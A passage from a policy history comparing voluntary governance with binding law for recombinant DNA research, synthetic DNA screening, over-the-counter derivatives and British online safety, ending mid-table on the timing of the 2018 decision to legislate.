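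Cities moved faster. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who often fought with the university, called public hearings. The city council halted the higher-risk research and appointed a citizens' review board, whose members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council adopted the board's report in February 1977.

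Time's *Doomsday* called the resulting standards only slightly stricter than NIH's, so the city had in effect written the NIH guidelines into law. Berkeley, Princeton and several other towns also made the guidelines mandatory, as did New York State and Maryland.

These local rules lasted, and companies came to like them. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) counts ninety communities around Boston with their own rules on recombinant DNA by 2024. In 1982 a technician at Biogen, a young company in Cambridge, poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink while the firm was negotiating with the city over a larger plant. The company's president took water samples from nearby sewers. Scheffler argues that firms preferred a city with settled rules to a neighbouring town with none, because an unregulated town might react to such an accident by banning the work. Investors could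 also price known rules more easily than the risk of public opposition.

### Britain's use of an existing act

Britain started at about the same time and with much the same science, but it had a binding rule by 1978. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist who helped organise Asilomar, also gave evidence to Lord Ashby's committee, the first in Britain to examine the subject.

| | United States | Britain |
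|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Scientists ask for a pause; NIH appoints a committee | Ashby's committee begins work |
| 1975 | NIH adopts the Asilomar statement as interim rules | Ashby reports that work can continue with precautions |
| 1976 | NIH guidelines | A second working party, under Sir Robert Williams, proposes a code of practice; the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group begins |
| 1977 | Bills in Congress; Cambridge ordinance | The advisory group reviews experiments case by case |
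| 1978 | The last bills fail; NIH relaxes its guidelines | Notification becomes compulsory in August |
| 1986 | Coordinated Framework | Notification rules remain in force |

Ministers made the 1978 rule under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which already let them issue regulations on workplace dangers, so they did not need a new act. The later section on connected devices and pipelines describes other rules made under existing powers. The British rule came about three and a half years after Ashby's report and about two years after the Williams report.

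The rule required only that anyone planning genetic manipulation, in a university or a company, first notify the Health and Safety Executive and the advisory group. The containment standards remained advice, although the general safety duties in the 1974 Act backed them. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, obligation and delegation rose while precision stayed low. Fredrickson saw a similar contrast in the original guidelines, where the Americans wrote an extensive code while the British set minimum rules and let them develop case by case.

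American agencies also used existing statutes, but later. When NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978, Joseph Califano, the health secretary, asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to examine how far their existing powers covered private research. The question became more urgent once companies wanted to release engineered organisms outdoors. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a field test of bacteria designed to protect crops from frost because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects.

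In June 1986, the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It divided the products of genetic engineering among the Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Agriculture, which would regulate them under existing laws on food, drugs, pesticides and plant pests. The White House reasoned that a product's risk depends on its properties and use, not on the technique that produced it. The framework was only a policy statement, but the agencies could now write binding rules under it. The Department of Agriculture did so in 1987, requiring permits for certain engineered organisms. By 1990, however, the EPA was refusing to attend meetings of the committee meant to coordinate the agencies.

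For products, then, the American lag was about twelve years from 1975. For laboratory research it is at least 51 years, because Congress never extended the guidelines to privately funded work. (A 2002 law does require laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens, including modified versions, to register with the government.)

The European Community took longer than Britain to pass binding law, but its law was broader. In 1978 the European Commission proposed a directive on recombinant DNA research, then withdrew it as fears faded, and in 1982 the member states settled for a non-binding recommendation that laboratories register their work. In April 1990 they adopted two directives, one on the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms and one on releasing modified organisms into the environment. By then companies had begun to develop modified crops, opposition had grown in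 Germany and Denmark, and the Commission wanted common rules for the single market.

### Why the American bills failed

One explanation is that new evidence removed the case for a law. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Scientists used K-12 in most of their experiments, so this finding addressed the fear that had started the debate. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of those who first raised the alarm now believed the research could be completely safe and were trying to block the strictest provisions of Kennedy's bill.

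Susan Wright, a historian of science, is sceptical of this account. In *Molecular Politics*, she argues that too much scientific uncertainty remained for the evidence to determine policy, and that the interests of researchers and the new biotechnology industry strongly influenced how people interpreted it.

Wright has a point about the timing. The Falmouth meeting mostly pooled what specialists already knew, and NIH did not adopt a formal programme for testing the risks until September 1979, after the bills had failed. The Falmouth consensus covered only work with E. coli K-12, but its conclusion about that strain has held up well. By 1983, Talbot wrote, thousands of laboratories had done this work over more than ten years without anyone demonstrating an actual hazard.

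Scientists also lobbied hard. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that many researchers at first asked Congress, in the spring of 1977, for uniform national rules because they feared a patchwork of local ones. They turned against the Senate bill after seeing its commission and penalties. Harvard cared most about a clause overriding local rules. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, the university withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened that clause, and a senior congressman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Advocates of regulation were split over the same issue, since some wanted towns to be free to set stricter standards. Cambridge's moderate ordinance probably also weakened the demand for a federal law by showing that local politicians would not necessarily ban the research.

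The argument that the guidelines worked well enough helps explain why nobody revived the bills, but it explains less about why they failed in 1977 and 1978, because most voluntary compliance came later. NIH created a formal route for companies to comply voluntarily only in January 1980. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees, and others had sought approval to make human insulin and growth hormone in large volumes. This is decent evidence of cooperation, though nobody knew how many companies did not take part, and NIH had only a limited ability to protect trade secrets that companies disclosed.

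The British case helps test all three explanations. British officials had the same evidence as American ones, and British scientists disliked controls about as much as their American counterparts. Britain still made notification compulsory in the year the last American bills failed. The evidence seems to explain why both countries later relaxed their containment standards, but not why only Britain made notification binding. British ministers needed only to issue a regulation under an existing act, while American supporters needed a new majority in both chambers and were still trying to build one when the evidence and the lobbying came.

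The case shows that evidence gathered during a voluntary phase can make a proposed law unnecessary, or at least much less urgent. This was possible partly because the feared harm was specific enough to investigate, and partly because someone was investigating it, unlike in British data protection. Reassuring evidence also applies only to the risk that was studied. The K-12 findings concerned laboratory accidents, so they did little to reassure people worried about modified crops, and the Community legislated in 1990 without any known disaster.

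After Asilomar, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory built a high-risk containment facility in Heidelberg. Cassata and de Chadarevian note that the relaxed guidelines soon made it obsolete. Governments would presumably have found the 1976 containment levels harder to lower if they had written them into statute.

### Who took part in the decisions

Critics objected at the time that scientists were regulating themselves. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent the Asilomar meeting an open letter. It argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and asked that the pause continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Kennedy similarly complained that scientists were making public policy in private, as Spivak, Cohen and Adashi recount in *Germ Line Gene Editing*.

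Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who served on the Cambridge review board, later listed ways the meeting could have been more open, such as inviting environmental groups, organisations concerned with workers' health and more experts on infectious disease. Including more of these experts would have helped on scientific grounds alone. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who attended, said the participants were mostly "innocents abroad" with little experience handling dangerous microbes. Fredrickson thought infectious disease experts would have recognised sooner how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. This suggests that a wider meeting might have produced looser rules.

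Krimsky conceded that opening up the process risked losing control of the issues. Defenders can also say that the public took part later. NIH debated the draft guidelines at an open meeting in February 1976 and eventually reserved at least six of the 25 voting seats on its committee for people with knowledge of fields such as law, ethics and public health. When Cambridge gave the decision to people who had known nothing about recombinant DNA, they endorsed nearly the same rules as the experts. This weakens both the argument that the experts' rules were reckless and the argument that the public could not have handled the question in 1975.

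Cobb (2025) notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Asilomar's narrow guest list also left out Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat. NIH's 1976 impact statement mentioned sabotage and biological warfare but treated them as hypothetical and difficult to discuss. Deliberate misuse became the main concern once people could buy DNA by post.

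### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies now build DNA from sequences customers supply, so someone who cannot obtain a dangerous virus might try to order its genes. Screening is meant to prevent this. The company compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, checks that the customer is legitimate, and follows up or refuses the order if something looks wrong.

The US Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in October 2010. It covered double-stranded DNA and asked companies to look for stretches of 200 base pairs (the units of the genetic code) that matched listed pathogens and toxins. Several large manufacturers had formed an industry consortium with its own screening protocol the year before. A revision in October 2023 extended the guidance to single-stranded DNA, RNA, customers and the makers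 of benchtop synthesis machines. It also asked companies to screen for matches as short as 50 units by October 2026.

Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because it costs money and a refused customer can go elsewhere. It also leaves gaps. In a test described in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and some suppliers may have judged the customer legitimate. Still, the test strengthened the case for a law, unlike the Falmouth findings, which had weakened it.

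The Biden administration then did what NIH had done in 1976 and made safety rules a condition of federal research funding. Following an executive order on AI, the White House science office issued a framework in April 2024 that required funding recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they screened orders. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with screening the government could verify and terms it could enforce. In July, his administration's AI Action Plan again called for compulsory screening at federally funded institutions. The 90-day deadline passed in August without a new framework, which for a time left buyers less certain about the rules than they had been before the order.

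A funding condition does not reach private buyers, the same gap it had in 1976. Closing that gap would take a statute or a regulation covering every supplier. At the end of 2025, fifteen years after the first guidance, no federal law required companies to screen orders. A 2023 bill to require such a regulation failed, and early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced another, which would have the Commerce Department write the rules. Britain's guidance for suppliers and customers, published in October 2024, was also voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen orders and check customers, whether or not public money paid for the DNA.

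## Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or whether a company repays its bonds. Traders buy and sell standard derivatives on exchanges. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties negotiate privately, usually with a dealer on one side. From 1995, American regulators relied on voluntary oversight of some of the largest dealers. In 2000, Congress passed a law to keep regulators out of this market. It did not pass a law imposing general duties on dealers until 2010, after a financial crisis.

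### How one dealer's failure spreads

Suppose a pension fund owns $100 million of a carmaker's bonds and worries that the carmaker will default. Through a contract called a credit default swap, Dealer A promises to cover any loss from a default over the next five years for $1 million a year. Dealer A doesn't want to carry the risk, so it buys the same protection from Dealer B for $900,000 a year and expects to keep the $100,000 difference.

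The carmaker then defaults, and its bonds fall in value to $40 million. Dealer A owes the pension fund $60 million and Dealer B owes Dealer A $60 million, so Dealer A loses nothing. But if Dealer B has gone bankrupt, Dealer A has to pay the $60 million from its own funds, on a trade that earned it $100,000 a year. If it can't, the pension fund loses money too, although it never dealt with Dealer B.

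Dealer A knew about its own contract with Dealer B but not about Dealer B's other contracts. If Dealer B had sold the same protection to ten dealers, it would owe them $600 million in total, and none of them would have known about the others' contracts. A regulator examining Dealer A's books would not have seen those contracts either. In the 1990s, no regulator had the power to examine some of the biggest dealers.

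The dealers knew about this danger. In April 1994 the Securities Industry Association (1994) wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, on behalf of eight investment banks. Its letter listed concerns that regulators had raised, including the possibility, "whether or not truly likely", that one dealer's default could seriously harm another.

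Statistics on this market usually give the notional amount, which is the $100 million in the example and far exceeds what anyone is likely to lose. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, put the notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives at $47.5 trillion in March 1995. Replacing all those contracts at market prices would have cost about $2.2 trillion, according to *Financial Derivatives* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

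### The 1995 framework

Interest rates rose sharply in 1994, and several companies reported large losses on derivatives. Gibson Greetings, a greeting card company, had bought increasingly complicated swaps from a subsidiary of Bankers Trust. The subsidiary gave Gibson valuations that understated Gibson's losses by more than half, and later paid a $10 million fine. Orange County, California, went bankrupt in December 1994 after losing an estimated $1.7 billion. In February 1995 Barings, a British bank, failed because one employee had lost more than $1 billion.

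The two biggest of these losses had little to do with the chain of dealers in the example. The Barings trader used futures and options listed on exchanges, and Orange County had mostly borrowed money to bet on interest rates staying low. GAO blamed poor internal controls and management in every case it reviewed. In May 1994, it had already identified a more relevant gap, which was that bank regulators could examine the big banks that dealt in derivatives, but nobody had similar powers over the affiliates through which five securities firms and three insurance companies did the same business. GAO asked Congress to put all major dealers under federal regulation.

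Members of Congress introduced six bills on derivatives in 1994, all before Orange County's bankruptcy. They included proposals to make dealers register with the SEC and to stop banks from speculating in derivatives. None passed, and four later bills were still in committee in July 1996.

On 9 March 1995 six securities firms, together called the Derivatives Policy Group, announced a framework for voluntary oversight as an alternative. They had worked it out with the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The six were CS First Boston, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Salomon Brothers. Bear Stearns, which had joined the 1994 letter, was not a member.

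| Subject | What the firms promised | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Management controls | To follow agreed internal controls and have outside auditors report on compliance | No penalty for a firm that broke or left the agreement |
| Reporting | Quarterly figures on revenue, credit quality and the 20 largest exposures | Trading partners appeared without names; a CFTC official doubted that this would help in a crisis |
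| Capital | To estimate, with their own computer models, a loss they should exceed only one week in 100 | No minimum level of capital; auditors gave no opinion on the models because no accepted standard for them existed |
| Clients | To give new non-professional clients a written statement of the main risks | The statement covered risks in general terms |

Five of the six sent reports to the American regulators. CS First Boston didn't, because its derivatives affiliate answered to the Bank of England.

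The Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995) reported that the firms hoped to head off legislation. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, told reporters that he had resisted asking for a law partly because he would not know precisely what to ask for. Agencies later made the same argument about nanotechnology, and in Levitt's case it was probably sincere. The bills of 1994 and 1995 might well have failed even without the framework, since Republicans had just won both chambers and Levitt didn't want a statute.

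By August 1996 the regulators had received every report the firms had promised, but the framework covered only part of the market. The Los Angeles Times reported that the six firms handled over 90% of the derivatives business, but that seems to be their share among securities firms only. According to GAO, among the 15 largest American dealers at the end of 1995, banks accounted for 67% of the notional amount, securities firms for 29% and insurers for 4%. The three insurers, which included American International Group (AIG), dealt through affiliates that had made no comparable promises and were, in GAO's words, "virtually unregulated".

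### Brooksley Born and the Act of 2000

American law generally required futures contracts to trade on an exchange unless the CFTC exempted them. In 1993 the agency exempted non-standard swaps negotiated between two parties, as the advocacy group Public Citizen recounts. Swaps then became more standardised, so it was less certain that the exemption covered them. If a court decided that a swap was an illegal future, the party losing money on it might not have to pay. Dealers had some reason to worry, because in 1995 the CFTC had penalised two companies after finding that one of them had sold illegal energy futures.

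On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, then chaired by Brooksley Born, issued a concept release on these contracts, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (CFTC, 1998). The CFTC proposed no rules but asked the public whether the exemptions still made sense and whether dealers needed requirements on matters such as capital, disclosure and clearing. The same day, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC expressed "grave concerns" in a *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998) and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction.

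The Treasury then proposed a bill to stop the CFTC from acting. Lawrence Summers, its deputy secretary, defended the bill in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, while Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, urged the senators to consider it very carefully. The Treasury's case was stronger than people sometimes admit, because a regulator can make people doubt contracts they have already signed merely by asking whether those contracts are lawful. By then the market had grown to about $72 trillion. But Congress could have removed that doubt by declaring the existing contracts valid, without taking away the power to regulate new ones.

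That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund in Connecticut, lost most of its capital. It held derivatives with a notional amount of roughly $1.4 trillion, much of it in contracts with the big dealers. Each dealer knew its own trades with the fund but not the total size of the fund's positions. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden collapse would make all the dealers sell at once, so it brought the fund's creditors together. Fourteen banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion to take over the fund.

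In October, after the rescue, Congress barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps for about six months. The fund's failure supported Born's case by showing how opaque the market was, but private creditors had paid for the rescue, so her opponents could also cite it as proof that the market could cope. Dealers responded with another set of voluntary recommendations on risk management, which a U.S. House committee examined in June 1999. Gerald Corrigan of Goldman Sachs, who had also led the Derivatives Policy Group, co-chaired the group that wrote them.

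Congressional leaders had meanwhile asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, to advise on the law. At a U.S. Senate hearing in February 2000, the chairman explained that the request followed both the hedge fund's near collapse and the CFTC's release. When the group reported in November 1999, Born had left office, and her successor joined the other three members in recommending that Congress exclude most over-the-counter derivatives from the futures law.

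The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which President Clinton signed on 21 December 2000 as part of a large spending bill, removed most over-the-counter derivatives contracts between financial firms and other large traders from the CFTC's authority. The SEC could still pursue fraud in swaps linked to securities, but the Act stopped it from requiring dealers to register or report them. The Act also overrode state gambling laws that might have made some of the contracts unenforceable.

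A voluntary phase can therefore lead to a statute that forbids regulation. The Act was binding, but it bound the regulators and gave dealers no new duties, so it was not hardening and the lag continued to run. It also made later hardening more difficult. British ministers had been able to make notification of genetic engineering compulsory under an existing act, and before 2000 an American agency could at least try something similar for swaps. Afterwards it needed a new majority in Congress. (Proposals to override state AI laws without equivalent federal rules could likewise leave a field with less law than it started with.)

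It is hard to judge how much harm this did. *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (2011), by the law professor Lynn Stout, blames the crisis chiefly on the Act, for suddenly removing very old limits on speculation. The change was less sudden than Stout suggests, since the CFTC had exempted many swaps seven years earlier. The regulators of the early 2000s probably would not have written strict rules even if Congress had let them. But the Act kept them from writing such rules later, when credit default swaps, still a small business in 2000, became a large one.

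### Clearing a backlog of unconfirmed trades

Voluntary action worked well on one narrow problem. After agreeing a trade, the two sides are supposed to confirm its terms in writing. In the early 2000s dealers in credit derivatives mostly did this by fax, and they fell behind as the number of trades grew. By September 2005 the 14 largest dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, 63% of them more than 30 days old, according to GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007). A British official called the situation "an accident waiting to happen".

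Hedge funds made the backlog worse by passing their side of a trade to someone else without telling the original dealer. The dealer sometimes learned of the transfer only when a payment arrived from an unfamiliar firm, which could take three months. These transfers accounted for 13% of trades but 40% of the older backlog. No dealer could stop the practice alone, because its clients would have moved to dealers that still allowed it.

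On 15 September 2005, the New York Fed called the 14 dealers to a meeting with their regulators from several countries. The dealers agreed to targets for reducing the backlog, moved more trades onto an electronic system and backed a rule requiring hedge funds to get consent before transferring a trade. They also sent regulators monthly data.

| | September 2005 | October 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All unconfirmed trades | 153,860 | 37,306 |
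| Unconfirmed for more than 30 days | 97,650 | About 5,500 |

The conditions were unusually favourable. Fourteen firms did most of the trading, and each already had a regulator that could put pressure on it. The firms also wanted the problem solved, because unconfirmed trades could cost them money, and the rule on transfers protected each of them from losing clients to the others. The regulators could count the backlog every month, so nobody could dispute whether it was shrinking.

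Some of the improvement did not last. *Derivatives processing backlogs worsen* describes a survey by the dealers' trade association, which found that the average backlog rose from 5.5 days' worth of business in 2006 to 6.6 in 2007, as trading volume jumped. But the dealers had also promised in 2006 to build a central electronic record of credit derivatives, which proved valuable when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Some people feared that sellers of protection on Lehman's debt would owe up to $400 billion. The record showed that most of these contracts cancelled out, and only about $5 billion changed hands through it.

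None of this made the dealers hold more capital or limit the protection they sold. Those measures would have reduced their profits, and the New York Fed didn't ask for them.

### The SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks

The SEC could regulate a securities firm but not the wider group that owned it, where much of the derivatives business took place. The SEC's *OTC Derivatives Dealers* (1998) created a lighter, optional form of registration for these dealers. In 2004 the agency offered to supervise entire investment banking groups. Under the SEC rule that set up the programme, a group that consented could use its own mathematical models to calculate how much capital its securities firm needed. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined.

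The SEC's programme was also attractive because European Union law required large foreign financial groups to have a supervisor for the whole group. The programme met this requirement without an act of Congress, so it removed foreign pressure for a statute, as the Safe Harbor arrangement did for personal data.

By late September 2008 none of the five was still an independent investment bank under the programme. JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns in a rescue, Lehman was bankrupt and Merrill had agreed to a sale. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies, which the Federal Reserve supervises. On 26 September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme. He said in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that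 the programme had been flawed from the beginning because firms could leave whenever they liked.

Cox had a motive to blame the SEC's lack of legal authority, since doing so shifted some of the responsibility to Congress. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* describes how the SEC's inspector general had just criticised the agency for poor oversight of Bear Stearns. Compulsory supervision had also just failed at Washington Mutual, a savings bank with a mandatory federal supervisor, which collapsed the day before his statement. The firms' option to leave was a defect, and it probably made supervisors more reluctant to press them. But the evidence doesn't show that the same officials would have stopped Bear Stearns if its participation had been compulsory.

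### AIG and the causes of the crisis

AIG was in the position of Dealer B. Its financial products unit had sold banks protection on securities backed by American mortgages, and by the crisis its derivatives exposure to those securities was about $79 billion, according to the majority report summarised by ThinkAdvisor (2011). Many of the contracts required AIG to hand over collateral if the securities lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. Both happened, and AIG ran out of cash. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, largely because nobody could tell which banks would fail if AIG did.

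The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded that over-the-counter derivatives had "contributed significantly" to the crisis, and it blamed AIG's rescue partly on the Act of 2000. It also found that deregulation had barred state insurance regulators from regulating AIG's swaps, even though the swaps resembled insurance (Insurance Journal, 2011). The states' record is less clear than this finding suggests, since New York's insurance department had itself advised in 2000 that some credit default swaps were not insurance.

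Only the commission's six Democratic appointees supported its conclusions (PropertyCasualty360, 2011), and Born was one of them. All four Republicans dissented. Peter Wallison blamed government housing policy, while the other three gave a longer list of causes, including a worldwide credit bubble.

There is a good case that derivatives were not the main cause of the crisis. The original losses came from mortgages that borrowers could not repay, and banks would have lost heavily on them even without swaps. Bear Stearns and Lehman fell mainly because they had financed long-term assets with loans that lenders could call in almost overnight. In mid-2008, credit default swaps made up less than a tenth of the notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives. About two thirds were interest rate contracts, which caused comparatively little trouble. Even AIG lost about $20 billion in 2008 by lending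 out securities that belonged to its insurance subsidiaries, which the states did regulate.

Defenders of the commission's finding can point to two ways derivatives made the crisis worse. Credit default swaps let investors bet many times over on the same mortgages, so losses could exceed the amount homeowners had borrowed. And because outsiders could not see who had sold protection to whom, fear spread to firms that may have been sound. The Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress* reports that this opacity seems to have made banks less willing to lend. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC in 2010, gave derivatives a "central role" among many causes. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, since derivatives seem to have enlarged and spread the crisis rather than started it.

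Whether AIG's derivatives contracts started the crisis may not matter much for the timing of legislation. AIG had needed an enormous public rescue because of those contracts, which Congress had chosen not to regulate, and that was enough to trigger a new law.

### New laws and the wait for duties

In September 2009, G20 leaders agreed at Pittsburgh that standardised over-the-counter derivatives should go through central clearing houses by the end of 2012 and trade on exchanges or electronic platforms where appropriate. They also wanted dealers to report all contracts to central databases and hold more capital against contracts that were not centrally cleared. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, then worked on turning these promises into consistent rules (FSB 2010).

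Central clearing is meant to break the chain in the example. Once Dealer A and Dealer B agree on their swap, a clearing house becomes the counterparty to each. It collects collateral from both and asks for more as prices change. If Dealer B fails, the clearing house pays Dealer A out of Dealer B's collateral and, if that is not enough, out of a fund to which all its members contribute. The clearing house itself could fail, so regulators have to watch it closely.

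President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, 15 years and four months after the Derivatives Policy Group published its 1995 framework. Title VII of the Act repealed most of the exclusions of 2000, required dealers to register and report their trades, and required central clearing for the types of swap that regulators selected. The Act replaced the framework, since a firm that had faithfully followed it would still have had to change how it traded, reported and held collateral. The main exception is the dealers' central record of credit derivatives, which was a precursor of the databases that the Act required.

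The European Union adopted a regulation on clearing and reporting on 4 July 2012. The voluntary phase before it was much shorter if counted from early 2009, when the European Commission got large dealers to promise to clear some credit default swaps in Europe.

The market had changed a good deal during the American voluntary phase. These BIS figures cover over-the-counter derivatives worldwide, in trillions of dollars. The 1995 survey differed somewhat from the later ones.

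| Stage | Date of figure | Notional amount | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | March 1995 | 47.5 | 2.2 |
| Born's concept release | June 1998 | 72 | 2.6 |
| Act excluding most swaps | December 2000 | 95 | 3.2 |
| New York Fed backlog effort | December 2005 | About 300 | 9.7 |
| Eve of the crisis | June 2008 | 673 | 20 |
| Dodd-Frank Act | June 2010 | 583 | 25 |
| EU regulation | June 2012 | 639 | 25 |

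The prospect of compulsory rules seems to have weakened the voluntary effort. The dealers had been sending regulators letters with new commitments since 2005, but their letter of March 2011 (G14 (2011)) promised only modest further work. *Latest ODSG letter shows dealer aims weakened by Dodd-Frank Act* reports that dealers had little interest in voluntary change when large mandatory reforms were on the way. This was a problem because the new duties took years to take effect.

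American regulators had to write dozens of detailed rules first. Dealers began registering with the CFTC at the end of 2012, and compulsory clearing started in March 2013, two years and eight months after the Act. In the EU, reporting began in February 2014 and compulsory clearing in June 2016, nearly four years after the regulation. Congress had assigned some swaps to the SEC, including credit default swaps on individual companies, and dealers in those swaps did not have to register until late 2021.

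## Online safety in Britain and Europe

Britain relied on voluntary schemes to deal with harmful material online from 1996 until the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. The government had promised the law in May 2018, so for the last five years of that period ministers already accepted that companies' self-policing was not working. The EU started later, with a narrower voluntary code on disinformation, and gave that code legal weight instead of replacing it.

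### From newsgroups to family filters

In August 1996 the Metropolitan Police sent British internet providers a list of more than 130 newsgroups, a kind of public discussion board, that it believed carried images of child abuse. The police warned that they might prosecute providers that kept carrying the newsgroups. Within weeks the providers, the police and the government had agreed on a scheme that became the Internet Watch Foundation. Members of the public report images to the foundation, and its analysts judge whether they are illegal. If they are, the foundation tells the company hosting them to take them down.

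According to the foundation's own figures, Britain hosted 18% of the child abuse material the foundation knew about in 1996 and less than 1% from 2003. Few voluntary schemes have a better record, but distributing these images was already a crime, so a provider that ignored a notice risked prosecution. The foundation could not remove images hosted abroad, so its members block access to them instead. In one month of the 2020 lockdown, they stopped at least 8.8 million attempts by British users to reach such material, according to the UK government's *Online Harms White Paper* (2020).

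No comparable law covered bullying, self-harm content or legal pornography. A Home Office task force on child protection, set up in 2001 according to the charity Childnet (2017), published good practice guidance for social networks in April 2008. That September the government set up the UK Council for Child Internet Safety. The council grew into a network of over 200 organisations (Global Partners Digital, *GPD’s thoughts on the UK’s Internet Safety Strategy green paper*) and wrote voluntary guidance.

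In July 2013 the prime minister, David Cameron, announced that the four largest broadband providers would ask customers whether they wanted a household-wide filter for pornography and other adult material. The companies mostly kept this promise, but most new customers declined the filter. A year later Ofcom, the communications regulator, found that 36% of new customers offered the filter accepted it at TalkTalk, 8% at Sky, 5% at BT and 4% at Virgin Media. The BBC's *New internet laws pledged as social media firms snub talks* noted that the filters also blocked some sex education and suicide prevention advice by mistake.

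The lag between voluntary rules and binding law is 27 years if counted from the 1996 scheme, but that scheme covered only images that were already illegal. For social networks, 2008 is the better starting point, which makes the lag about 15 years. The voluntary phase ended sooner for video-sharing platforms based in Britain, because ministers made binding rules for them in autumn 2020 to implement an EU directive.

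### The green paper and the decision to legislate

The UK government's *Internet Safety Strategy*, a consultation paper published in October 2017, proposed a code of practice for social media companies, an annual report on how they handled complaints, and an industry levy to pay for safety work. LINX's *UK Government publishes Internet Safety Green Paper* reported that the levy would be voluntary, though ministers said legislation might support it later.

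The code's status confused people. The Digital Economy Act 2017 required the government to write a code but did not require companies to follow it, so ministers could call it a "statutory code", as they did in 2018, even though it was soft law. According to the website Parallel Parliament, a minister told Parliament in early 2018 that the code, the levy and the reports would go ahead "on a voluntary basis", and that the government would consider regulation if necessary.

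On 20 May 2018 the UK government announced that it would legislate. The culture secretary, Matt Hancock, said he had invited the 14 biggest companies to talks and only four had come. He told the BBC that this gave him "a big impetus" to push the proposal through. The five companies that had replied to the government's consultation ran only 12 of the 39 platforms that the NSPCC, a children's charity, had identified as the ones children used most, according to the *Government response to the Internet Safety Strategy Green Paper* (2018).

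The absences mattered because the companies that took part, such as Facebook and Google, were already doing the most. Hancock complained that Musical.ly, an app with over a million British users, had not shown up. A code that only the largest companies followed would have missed the newer apps that children were moving to. The 14 derivatives dealers that the New York Fed called in had reached an agreement, but unlike most social media companies, each already had a regulator.

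Charities and technology companies disagreed in their replies to the consultation. The NSPCC said that successive voluntary codes had produced no significant, lasting effect, and other charities wanted a regulator that could impose large fines. The technology companies wanted self-regulation to continue and pointed to their successes. Companies told the government that they already met its expectations, but many users reported abuse that nobody had dealt with.

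The UK government's evidence about users' experiences was fairly weak. Its press release, *New laws to make social media safer*, announced that six in ten people had seen inappropriate or harmful content. That figure came from an online survey about internet safety, in which 296 of the roughly 490 people who chose to answer the question said yes, so it is a poor guide to the public as a whole.

Hancock's explanation is probably right but incomplete. The "proposal to legislate" he wanted to push through must have existed before the companies stayed away, and the prime minister, Theresa May, had said in January that the government was reviewing platforms' liability for illegal content. Hancock was also less firm in private. Minutes uncovered by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (*Revealed*, 2020) show that he met Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, later that May. He offered to move from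 "threatening regulation" to collaborating on proportionate legislation, and Zuckerberg threatened to pull Facebook's investment out of Britain.

### Which events came before the decision

The dates don't support the explanation, common in later accounts, that two tragedies led the government to legislate. JD Supra, a legal news site, described the April 2019 White Paper as responding most immediately to the terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, and to the suicide of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen images of self-harm online.

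| Event | Date | Before or after the decision of 20 May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Charities ask for a binding code and a regulator | October to December 2017 | Before |
| Molly Russell dies | November 2017 | Before, but not yet national news |
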